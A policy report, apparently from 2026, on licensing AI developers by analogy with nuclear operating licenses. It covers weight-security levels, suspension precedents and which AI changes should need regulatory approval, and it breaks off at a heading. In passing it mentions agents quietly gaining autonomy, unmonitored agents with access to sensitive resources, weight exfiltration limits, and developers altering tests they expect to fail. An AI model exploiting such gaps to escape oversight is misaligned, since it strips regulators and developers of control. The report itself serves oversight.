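# Continuing conditions and revocation of an international license for AI developers

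## What an AI developer license would be and how nuclear licensing works

An AI developer license would be a public authority's permission for a named company to train or run the AI models the rules cover. The company could not legally do either without it. No international license of this kind exists. Researchers and campaigners have proposed licensing in several forms since 2023, and the nuclear industry is the natural model because a nuclear operator must keep satisfying a regulator for as long as it has a plant. It is unclear what a developer would have to keep doing to hold its license and what conduct would justify revoking it. It is even less clear what revocation would change for a company that still had its models, its engineers and a contract for rented computers.

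In this report, the licensee is the company that holds the license, and the license conditions are the duties it must keep meeting. The licensing authority, national or international, grants the license and supervises the licensee. It can order a suspension, which temporarily halts some or all of the licensed activity without ending the license, or a revocation, which permanently withdraws the license for cause.

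### Weights, training and compute

An AI model at issue here is a program whose behavior depends on a very large collection of numbers, called the model weights. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) explains that the weights start out random, when the model can do nothing, and that training on huge amounts of data adjusts them until the model can help with software or pass a bar exam. After training, the weights are a file. To run the model, someone loads the file onto suitable chips, which compute responses to requests. Anyone with the file and enough chips can do this, whether or not the developer agrees.

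The chips and the data centers that house them are called compute. Some developers own their compute, but Smith notes that many others rent it from or partner with compute providers such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. A firm can therefore build one of the most capable models in the world without owning the data center it uses.

Public release is a separate step. A developer can use a model inside the company to write code or run experiments before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. A licensing rule that begins at release doesn't cover this internal use or anything that goes wrong during training. Smith's example is a data center with weak security, from which a rival state steals the model before the developer has offered it to any customer.

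### License and registration

A licensing authority assesses each applicant against a standard and can refuse a license or later revoke it, whereas a registration authority accepts any complete form and keeps a list of who is operating.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is a good recent example of registration. It would make large AI developers publish safety frameworks, pay for outside audits and report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models, as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, over the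 previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

Such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its principal owners, and three people to contact. The company renews it every year, or sooner if the details change or a model changes hands. This differs from a license because the provision includes no safety test and no step at which an official approves or refuses the filing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls the result the first federal registry of frontier developers.

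The penalty is also consistent with a registry. A developer that operates without a statement owes $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about one percent of the average yearly AI spending that brings a company under the rule. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, but the company could satisfy it by filing the statement.

So far, American lawmakers have been readier to license the people who check AI developers than the developers themselves. The same bill would require the very largest developers to hire an "independent verification organization" to assess their safety practices, and those organizations would need a license from the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Before granting one, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its assessment plan is adequate. The bill also lists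 findings that require revocation, among them a misleading plan, a failure to follow the plan, and a loss of independence. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's governor signed two laws in September that set up frameworks for certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

### The developer or the model

A developer license also differs from model approval, in which the authority examines one product, usually just before release, and its decision covers only that product. Senate negotiators were discussing something close to model approval in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of a draft that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe and let the company contest the decision in federal court. The negotiators had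 not published any text.

Smith describes several ways to license AI development. A government could require one license before development starts, which the developer would keep only by meeting certain requirements throughout training and deployment. It could instead require a separate license for each stage, so that Microsoft would need one for the data center, OpenAI would need another to train a model there, and OpenAI would need a third to offer the finished model to customers. Or it could license only deployment, and refuse the license if the developer had trained the model carelessly. The single license with continuing requirements is closest to nuclear practice.

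The case for licensing the developer rather than each model is that many of the hazards are not specific to any one model. An examiner looking at one finished product sees little of who can log in to the servers that hold the weights, whether a worried engineer can reach someone with the authority to stop a training run, or how the company treats models it never releases. A developer license also stays in force between releases, when an authority that licensed individual models would have nothing to decide.

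Revoking a developer's license is less targeted, though, than withdrawing approval from one model, because it stops all of the company's products, including models nobody has complained about. An authority may well put off revoking a license for that reason. Smith adds that heavy or overly complex requirements could entrench the handful of companies able to meet them.

### How the proposal developed

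Early calls for licensing AI came partly from the industry. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that he would create an agency that licenses AI work above a certain level of capability and can revoke those licenses. Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework that included licensing for advanced models, which Smith cites as evidence of growing support for licensing.

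*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) laid the academic groundwork. It lists three things a government would need: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a means of enforcing the standards. Licensing is one option for enforcement, alongside ordinary enforcement powers. In this scheme, registration and licensing serve different purposes, and a government could adopt registration without licensing, which is roughly what the FRONTIER Act would do.

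ControlAI, a campaign group, went further in *A Narrow Path* (2024), proposing a three-tier license that covers compute, training and applications separately. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published an argument that frontier developers should be regulated based on features of the company, such as its spending on research and development, because the computation behind any one model is a poor proxy for risk and quickly becomes outdated. This approach could be used with or without a license. The FRONTIER Act uses both measures, so a company must cross a computation threshold and a spending threshold before the heavier duties apply.

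In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to be lethal by default, published a draft treaty that would prohibit training above a set amount of computation rather than license it, as the other proposals would. There would be no licenses to revoke above that limit. Enforcing a ban would still involve many of the same practical problems as licensing, because the authority must also find the chips and establish what companies are running on them.

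### The American position in late 2026

The US government has formally declined to require licenses for new AI models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on June 2, 2026. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026) describes the order as a voluntary framework for models not yet released. *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, from the law firm Akin Gump, notes that earlier drafts would have given the government 90 days of access before release and that the final order cut this to 30.

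Critics answer that a de facto licensing system has emerged anyway. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites the events that followed. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which led to their removal from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said it did so at the government's request. On July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly completed the framework the order called for and kept it secret.

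The Center for American Progress opposes this administration, but its account of OpenAI's launch rests on the company's own words, and the order's disclaimer does little to rebut it. The disclaimer limits what one section of the order authorizes but leaves older powers untouched, including export control, which the Commerce Department used. It is less clear that "licensing" is the right word. The think tank describes something closer to model-by-model approval under a standard that outsiders cannot read. No company holds a license under this system, so none has conditions to cite in its defense or a procedure to invoke if officials change their minds.

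Two bills from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would put some of this power into statute, though neither would license developers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, and the penalty for disobeying would be up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That is two thousand times the FRONTIER Act's penalty for failing to register.

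Neither had got far by the autumn. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was introduced and referred to two House committees on July 23. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that a month later one of its cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was still pressing for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found on September 17 that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Lau and colleagues wrote that efforts to pass binding safeguards had stalled by October 1, after Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

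The White House meanwhile preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the president that commits their companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Several of these would make sensible license conditions, but under the accord there is no license to revoke if a company drops one.

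### The nuclear operating license

Nuclear regulators have issued licenses with continuing conditions for about seventy years. These regulators are national, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the United States and the Office for Nuclear Regulation in Britain. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a body linked to the United Nations, inspects nuclear material but does not license power plants. The regulator grants the license to a named operator for a particular plant or site, after reviewing both the design and the organization that plans to run it. An American operator cannot transfer its license to another company without the Commission's written consent.

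A nuclear operator must meet the conditions of its license for as long as it holds the license. An American power reactor license runs for up to 40 years, and the Commission can renew it for up to 20 more at a time. Throughout, the operator must keep the reactor within written technical limits and follow standing rules on security, staffing, reporting and other matters. Britain attaches the same 36 standard conditions to every nuclear site license, covering subjects such as staff training, incident records, changes to the plant and its eventual dismantling. The license and its remaining conditions stay in force through decommissioning, because the site still holds radioactive material after the reactor stops producing power.

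Both regulators can amend a license while it is in force, for instance when an accident elsewhere exposes a weakness that nobody had considered. Both can also revoke a license, and the American Commission can suspend one. An operator that met every requirement when its plant opened can therefore lose its license many years later because of how it has run the plant since. An AI developer license would have the same feature, which suits a technology whose hazards change as fast as AI's do.

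The comparison fails in three ways. First, a nuclear plant cannot move, so inspectors can still find it after the regulator revokes its license. Large data centers are also conspicuous and immobile, but a developer's work is not tied to any of them. A company that loses access to one data center can try to rent space in another, possibly in another country.

Operators also keep accounts of their nuclear material, and international inspectors compare these with what is physically there. The inspectors use defined quantities, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, which the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. If a thief takes fuel, a careful count can reveal the loss. But a thief who copies model weights leaves the original file in place, so an inspector could check the developer's storage afterward and find nothing missing.

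The most serious difference is that anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them, which is impossible with a reactor or its fuel. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Some developers publish their weights; Smith gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download and modify. A nuclear regulator that closes a plant has to deal with one known object, but an AI licensing authority that revoked a license would first have to find out how many copies of the model existed. It would depend on the company that had lost the license for much of that information.

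## Security conditions: protecting the model weights

Security comes first among the license conditions because nobody can undo the theft of model weights. The licensing authority can order a developer to do a skipped safety review late, but punishing a developer after a theft still leaves the thief with a copy of the weights.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, introduced the scale of security levels that developers and regulators now refer to. According to the report, at least one leading model, and perhaps two, had already leaked beyond recovery. It cites leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in early 2024.

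A thief also avoids nearly all of the cost of building a model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief would also need the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The developer's usage limits and monitoring would not apply to the stolen copy.

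A developer that protects its model weights can still lose valuable research know-how, which sits in source code, messages and people's heads, and which an engineer can pass on in a brief conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting this know-how. A license could cover both weights and know-how, but inspectors will always find it easier to check on a file than on what engineers have told other people.

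### The five security levels

RAND's researchers sorted attackers into five classes by resources and capabilities, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and asked experts which class could carry out each one. Each security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against one class of attacker, and it includes all the measures of the levels below.

| Level | Attacker | Networks and access | Hardware | Staff | Buildings |
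|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs | Modern devices that block malicious code | Basic training for new employees | The cloud provider's ordinary security |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, encryption in transit | Hardware login keys, tracking of all network devices | Regular training and drills | Guards, visitor logs |
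| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage, access through software that makes copying hard | Dedicated devices for the weights | A program against insider threats | Sweeps for intruders and unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage with a hardware cap on outgoing data | Chips that shield the weights during use, audited device code | Occasional integrity tests | More guards, no outside devices near the weights |
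| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network | Mathematically verified key components, very few suppliers | Supervision of everyone with access | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for a license. SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3 the developer has to assume that an attacker may already work for the company, so it lets fewer people reach the weights and gives them a restricted interface instead of the file itself. Some experts wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable.

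SL4 sets its critical limits in hardware, on the assumption that software will fail. One limit is a cap on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. At one million bits a second, a thief would need about 93 days to copy out a one-terabyte file (eight trillion bits), which gives the security team a good chance of noticing. Some of the experts thought such caps extremely useful, but others expected them to fail and to seriously harm legitimate work.

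The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about security levels SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the view that no defense would seriously hinder the most capable states. An authority that required SL4 in a license would therefore be taking a side in that dispute. RAND also judged SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024 and said that its benchmarks were not a compliance regime.

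### Current rules and claims

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign as a way of complying with the AI Act, doesn't set a security level. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each developer to write a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it means to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. The first two groups are roughly the SL3 attackers, so SL3 is a fair reading of the minimum. Developers largely decide for themselves whether to plan for a foreign intelligence service.

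The code also lists default measures, including encryption, background checks, a register of every device that stores the weights, and a check, at least every six months, of who has access. A developer may substitute another measure if it achieves the same objective and the developer justifies the change to the EU's AI Office. The code calls for regular outside security reviews only where the developer's own expertise is inadequate. The security duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it would continue even if the developer stopped operating.

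The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, doesn't specify which attackers developers must be able to stop either. A large developer's published framework would have to explain how it protects nonpublic weights from unauthorized modification or transfer, and an outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed it. A developer with a weak framework could pass that audit unless the framework fell short of the Commerce Department's minimum requirements. The bill does count weight theft as a critical safety incident, which is subject to reporting deadlines.

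Developers themselves claim fairly modest security for their model weights. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company then met SL3. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model under its own ASL-3 standard (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is not SL3. It covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It leaves out sophisticated insiders. Anthropic spelled out that exclusion only days before the release, and a company that decides which attackers its standard covers can also change that decision when a product is due.

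Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective July 8). The policy mentions SL4 only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone. It recommends roughly SL4 for models able to replace a developer's entire research staff. Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes closer monitoring and "moonshot" security research, which it reported launching in April 2026, but no promise to reach SL4. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework also treated the levels as recommendations, from SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model could do.

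An incident at Anthropic's suppliers shows that insider risk is a practical concern. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, but these were low-level contractors, and a determined insider would have tried for more.

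*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the highest security level. It describes the attacker as the equivalent of about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It proposes keeping the weights on a network with no outside connections, in enclaves that run only approved code. Each enclave occupies a single building. Larger transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across distant sites. Access to the most sensitive areas requires the deepest vetting and at least two people present.

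The aim is for developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. A licensing authority that wanted SL5 by 2029 would have to announce the requirement about now, because developers cannot retrofit shielded buildings or new chip features at short notice. It would probably also have to limit the requirement to models used internally, since a network with no outside connections cannot serve customers.

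### A list of measures or a test

An authority could write the security condition as a list of measures, such as encrypting the weights, keeping a register of copies and checking access rights every six months. Inspectors can verify such measures quickly, and the developer knows what it has to do. But a list can become outdated as attackers' tools improve. RAND's benchmarks date from 2024, and Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Anthropic's Mythos has since become the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. A measure that would have stopped an amateur in 2024 may not stop an amateur helped by such a model. A list can also distract a developer from its particular weaknesses, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine, which would let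 a thief bypass the other protections.

A license could instead require a result, for instance that a team with a stated budget, skill and period of access fails to get the weights out. This handles new attack methods better, because the testers can use them, but a test covers only the attacks somebody tried. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Lowering that limit to 3 percent takes about a hundred attempts, all of them failures. Even these figures understate the risk, because one team's attempts tend to resemble each other and an intelligence service may know a method the testers don't.

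Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a lighter legal duty, under which developers would secure their whole development environment, share details with a designated agency on request, and regularly test their own defenses. Each company would therefore be assessing its own security. Under a stronger condition, the authority would specify the kind of attacker developers must defend against, set a short list of minimum measures, and send its own testers, as nuclear regulators already do.

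### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

American rules define a "design basis threat", the attack that every nuclear power plant must be able to defeat. The public version describes a well-trained and determined group, willing to kill and die, with automatic weapons, explosives and possibly an accomplice inside the plant. It also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The size of the group and other details are secret.

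At least once every three years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests each plant with a mock attack. A trained team, using laser equipment instead of live ammunition, tries to reach and "destroy" a set of equipment whose loss would damage the reactor fuel. The plant's guards try to stop them, while a separate shift protects the real plant. If the guards lose, the operator must add temporary protection at once and then fix the underlying weakness. Operators know the date well in advance, which makes the exercise easier to defend against than a real attack, yet mock attackers in the 1990s exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the licensed plants they tested.

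An AI version of this test would be cheaper to run. The authority could have the developer store a decoy file of random numbers, with the same size and defenses as the real weights, and then hire a team to steal it. At least one member of the team should start with an ordinary employee's access. RAND already lists manual and automated attempts to extract the weights among its SL4 measures.

The comparison is weakest when the attacker is a state. American rules don't require nuclear operators to defend against enemies of the United States, including foreign governments, because that is the government's job. But foreign governments are the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. Belfield expects developers may need help from their own country's intelligence and security agencies at those levels.

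Testing a developer's security is awkward under an international license, because the authority's members might include the government whose spies the developer is trying to keep out. The authority's inspectors would read the results of tests on the developer's defenses. Anthropic's suggestion that developers and states bound by a credible common regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights seems optimistic, because countries that sign arms control treaties still spy on each other. A security condition that assumed this spying would stop would be weakest against the most capable attackers.

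### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

For more than two and a half years, Japan's nuclear regulator kept TEPCO from restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the largest nuclear plant in the world by capacity, because of security failures. TEPCO is the Tokyo utility that also ran Fukushima Daiichi. In September 2020, a TEPCO employee used a colleague's identity card to get into the plant's central control room. Early in 2021, the regulator found that intruder-detection equipment had failed at several locations over the previous year and that TEPCO's substitute measures were inadequate. For more than 30 days, someone could have entered undetected at some of those locations. The regulator gave the detection failures its most serious rating.

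On April 14, 2021, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. TEPCO could not load fuel into a reactor, so it could not restart one. It kept its license, its staff and its duty to maintain the site. The order had no end date and would last until the plant qualified again for the normal level of inspection. TEPCO had to show that its physical protection was strong, that it could find and correct its own faults, and that the improvements would last. The regulator divided these requirements into 27 points. In May 2023 it found four of them unresolved and kept the order in place. It lifted the order on December 27, 2023, after further inspections, a site visit by its commissioners and a meeting with TEPCO's president.

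The order is a good model for suspension because it blocked the one step that everything else depended on and left the rest of the organization able to make repairs. The AI equivalent would be to forbid new training runs and new copies of the weights. TEPCO also had to do more than show that the broken sensors worked again, which is sensible when the fault lies in how a company is run.

However, the order harmed TEPCO less than its length suggests. None of the plant's seven reactors had run since March 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster, and three had been shut since an earthquake in 2007. Restarting any of them also required local political consent, and the first restarted only in January 2026, two years after the order ended. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether a regulator would keep such an order in place for 32 months if it stopped an operating business.

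### Whether an AI developer could stand idle that long

A 32-month shutdown would do far more damage to an AI developer than to a reactor's owner, because a reactor that has been idle for three years can still produce the same electricity, and customers still want it. A developer that stopped training in April 2024 would restart in December 2026. In September 2024 Belfield still listed GPT-5, Gemini 2, Claude 4 and Llama 4 as future models, so the developer would have missed that whole generation and the ones after it. Investors would be unlikely to wait for such a company, and its home government would be unlikely to stay out of the authority's decision.

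GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic found this commitment hard to maintain and rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument is weaker under a license, because every licensed rival must meet the same security condition, but it still applies to developers in countries outside the system.

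A complete halt as long as TEPCO's would probably put a developer out of business, so an authority would hesitate to order one, and developers would know it. Shorter and narrower orders are more believable. A developer can withdraw excess access rights in a day and track down stray copies of the weights in a few weeks, and an authority could reasonably stop all new training until the developer had done both. Rebuilding a data center takes longer, so the authority could instead bar work on the most capable models and let the developer continue with weaker ones. The European Commission's code already exempts a model from its security duties if anyone can download a more capable one.

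## Safety management conditions and changes that need approval

A developer whose model weights are fully secure from theft can still cause an accident, for example by giving a model too much freedom on the company's own servers. A license would therefore need to require a safety management system, which is the set of arrangements a developer uses to control its own hazards. The company names the people responsible for safety, works out what could go wrong and sets limits on its operations. It also reviews changes before making them, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds.

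Nuclear operators have worked this way for decades. The British version is the easiest to study because the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) sets out all 36 standard license conditions in 24 pages.

### The British conditions

Most of the conditions set a goal and leave the details to the operator, which knows the plant best and, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation puts it, "remains responsible for safety". A typical condition tells the operator to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for training or for emergencies. The regulator can then require the operator to submit any part of those arrangements for approval. Once a part is approved, the operator can't change it unless the regulator approves the change.

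Only suitably qualified and experienced people may do work that could affect safety. If the regulator notifies the operator that it considers an authorized supervisor unfit, that person must stop supervising. The operator must also have a safety committee of at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of its operations. It can't meet without an independent member, and the regulator must receive a full record of each meeting within 14 days. The committee only advises, but an operator that intends to reject its advice must tell the regulator and give reasons. An AI license could copy this rule almost unchanged. Managers could still release a model against the committee's advice, but the company would have to tell the authority about the disagreement.

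Hazard analysis goes into the safety case, a set of documents that justifies the plant's safety at every stage from design to dismantling. The safety case identifies the limits the operator must always stay within, and staff work from written instructions that implement those limits. For an AI developer, a limit might be how long an agent can run before a person checks its work. When a supervisor notices something that may affect safety, the operator must act on it, investigate and keep a record. The operator must also reassess its safety cases periodically.

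A separate condition requires the operator to sort modifications and experiments by safety significance, document why each is safe and, where appropriate, divide the work into stages. The regulator can require its consent before a stage begins, and can order a halt at any point.

### Keeping enough competent people

Condition 36 requires the operator to keep enough money and staff to run the site safely, and to control any organizational change that may affect safety. Before each reorganization, the operator compares the proposal with its "nuclear baseline", which the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* describes as the operator's demonstration that its structure, staffing and skills are sufficient.

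The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors, applies the condition to corporate headquarters as well as the plant, and to changes on the board. The operator must grade each change by the harm it could do, leaving aside any precautions. Inspectors watch for "salami slicing", which means splitting a large change into small ones that each escape serious review. They also check that the people in baseline posts can realistically do the work, not just that the posts are filled. Persistent staff shortages and late maintenance can be signs that the operator is short of money. The regulator can halt a reorganization if it is not satisfied.

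The industry seems to accept this reasoning. In *Organisational Capability Working Group*, the Safety Directors' Forum, a British industry body, calls a lack of organizational capability a common theme in major accidents, including Bhopal and Fukushima.

At least one AI developer has made a change that would have triggered such a condition. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. Under a British-style condition, the company would first have had to show who would take over the work. A licensing authority could not have made the two leaders stay, but it could have restricted work on the most capable models until OpenAI had competent replacements.

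### The American rule on plant changes

A regulator that had to approve every change would soon have an unmanageable backlog. A US federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, determines which changes a nuclear reactor operator may make without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval. Whether a change needs approval depends on the plant's final safety analysis report, in which the operator describes the plant and analyzes the accidents that could happen there.

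Under the rule, which appears in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator needs a license amendment if a change would alter the technical limits written into the license. It also needs one if the change would meet any of eight criteria:

- Four concern accidents and equipment failures that the report already covers. The change must not make either of them more than minimally more likely, or their consequences more than minimally worse.
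- Two concern new hazards: a different type of accident, or an equipment failure with a different result.
- One protects the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material.
- One covers departures from the methods of evaluation behind the plant's safety analysis.

If none of these applies, the operator can make the change without approval. It must record why approval wasn't needed and report all such changes to the Commission at least every 24 months. A rule for newer reactors, eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*, also expressly covers organizational changes.

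A staff paper from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) explains that the operator applies the criteria itself. This keeps the rule workable, but if the operator misclassifies a change, the Commission may not see a summary of it for up to two years unless an inspector finds it first. The operator could also avoid needing approval for a large change by splitting it into smaller ones, because each change is measured against a report that already includes the earlier ones. Ten changes that each made an accident 5 percent more likely would together make it 63 percent more likely (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

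For AI, the criterion on methods is probably the most useful, because a company that expects to fail a test has a reason to change the test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote this criterion in 1999 to keep control of the safety margins in operators' calculations. Its proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would relax the criterion by letting an operator switch methods without the Commission's approval if the Commission had approved the operator's program for validating them. Operators could also use numerical risk estimates, such as the frequency of core damage, to show that a change made an accident only minimally more likely. That may be reasonable for reactors with decades of operating data. AI developers have no comparable figure for the chance that a model escapes their control, so an AI authority shouldn't copy the relaxed version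 yet.

### Which AI changes should need approval

An AI version of the rule would need a safety case that the authority had already approved. The developer would then ask whether a change made any accident in it more likely or more harmful, allowed a new kind of accident, or altered a test on which the case relied. The results might look like this:

| Event | The developer may proceed alone | The authority must approve first |
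|---|---|---|
| New training run | A run within the scale and methods the safety case covers | A larger run or a new training method |
| More autonomy in internal use | New tasks under the same permissions and monitoring | Access to the weights, to the monitoring system or to the training of later models without human review |
| Change to safeguards | A stricter safeguard, or a replacement that does at least as well on approved tests | A weaker safeguard, a higher danger threshold or a new test |
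| Loss of safety staff | Ordinary turnover with competent replacements | A reorganization that cuts the team or leaves essential work uncovered |
| Merger | A purchase that leaves control of the models unchanged | A new owner, or new control over the weights or over release decisions |

The nuclear rule doesn't suit training runs well. A nuclear engineer can calculate fairly well how new fuel will behave, but a developer often doesn't know what a model can do until after training. Approval before training would rest largely on guesswork, so the British practice of consent in stages makes more sense. The authority could approve the run, then require consent before the company used the model internally and again before release.

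AI agents used inside a developer can gain autonomy through small changes that nobody treats as a decision. For example, an engineer may give an agent one more permission to save time, and a colleague may copy the setting. The authority should therefore approve an outer limit on what agents may do unsupervised, and assess the combined effect of all changes since its last approval. The authority cannot approve or refuse some other changes, such as several safety staff resigning at once. For these, the license could require the developer to report the staffing gap and hold back its riskiest work until it has filled the gap.

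The main drawback of requiring approval would be delay. If a developer needed approval four times a year, and each request took 60 days and could not overlap with another, the developer would spend 240 days a year waiting. The authority would need deadlines, enough staff to meet them, and a short list of events that require approval.

Approval also can't catch changes that nobody intended. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists direct training on misaligned behavior during a production run and an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's automated filters that the company hadn't noticed earlier. Nobody would have requested approval for any of these, so internal audits and monitoring have to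 find such lapses, and the license should require the developer to report them.

### Safety frameworks under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, every large developer would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework would have to cover the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, how it tests for them, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It would also have to cover incidents, internal governance and the use of outside assessors. Much of this overlaps with the British conditions. The list doesn't include keeping enough competent staff, although the yearly audit would examine whether the senior people responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out.

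The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines a "material modification" as a significant change to the framework, including a change in how the developer assesses, mitigates or manages catastrophic risk. The developer must publish a justification within 30 days of making one but doesn't need approval. A company could raise a danger threshold on June 1, release a model on June 2 that the old threshold would have blocked, and publish its justification on July 1. Missing that deadline could cost up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no standard for the justification. The bill also bans knowingly inaccurate statements only in the reports published with new models, so the ban doesn't cover the justification.

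The bill does limit the developer's freedom somewhat. The Commerce Department would review its minimum requirements for frameworks every year. At the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, the licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework is adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months, so in the June example its report could come long after the release. It would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a lot of room for argument because nobody can estimate either one well.

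This approach is becoming normal in the United States. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the yearly review and 30-day publication rule in an earlier draft closely followed state legislation in California, New York and Illinois.

### How developers' own frameworks have held up

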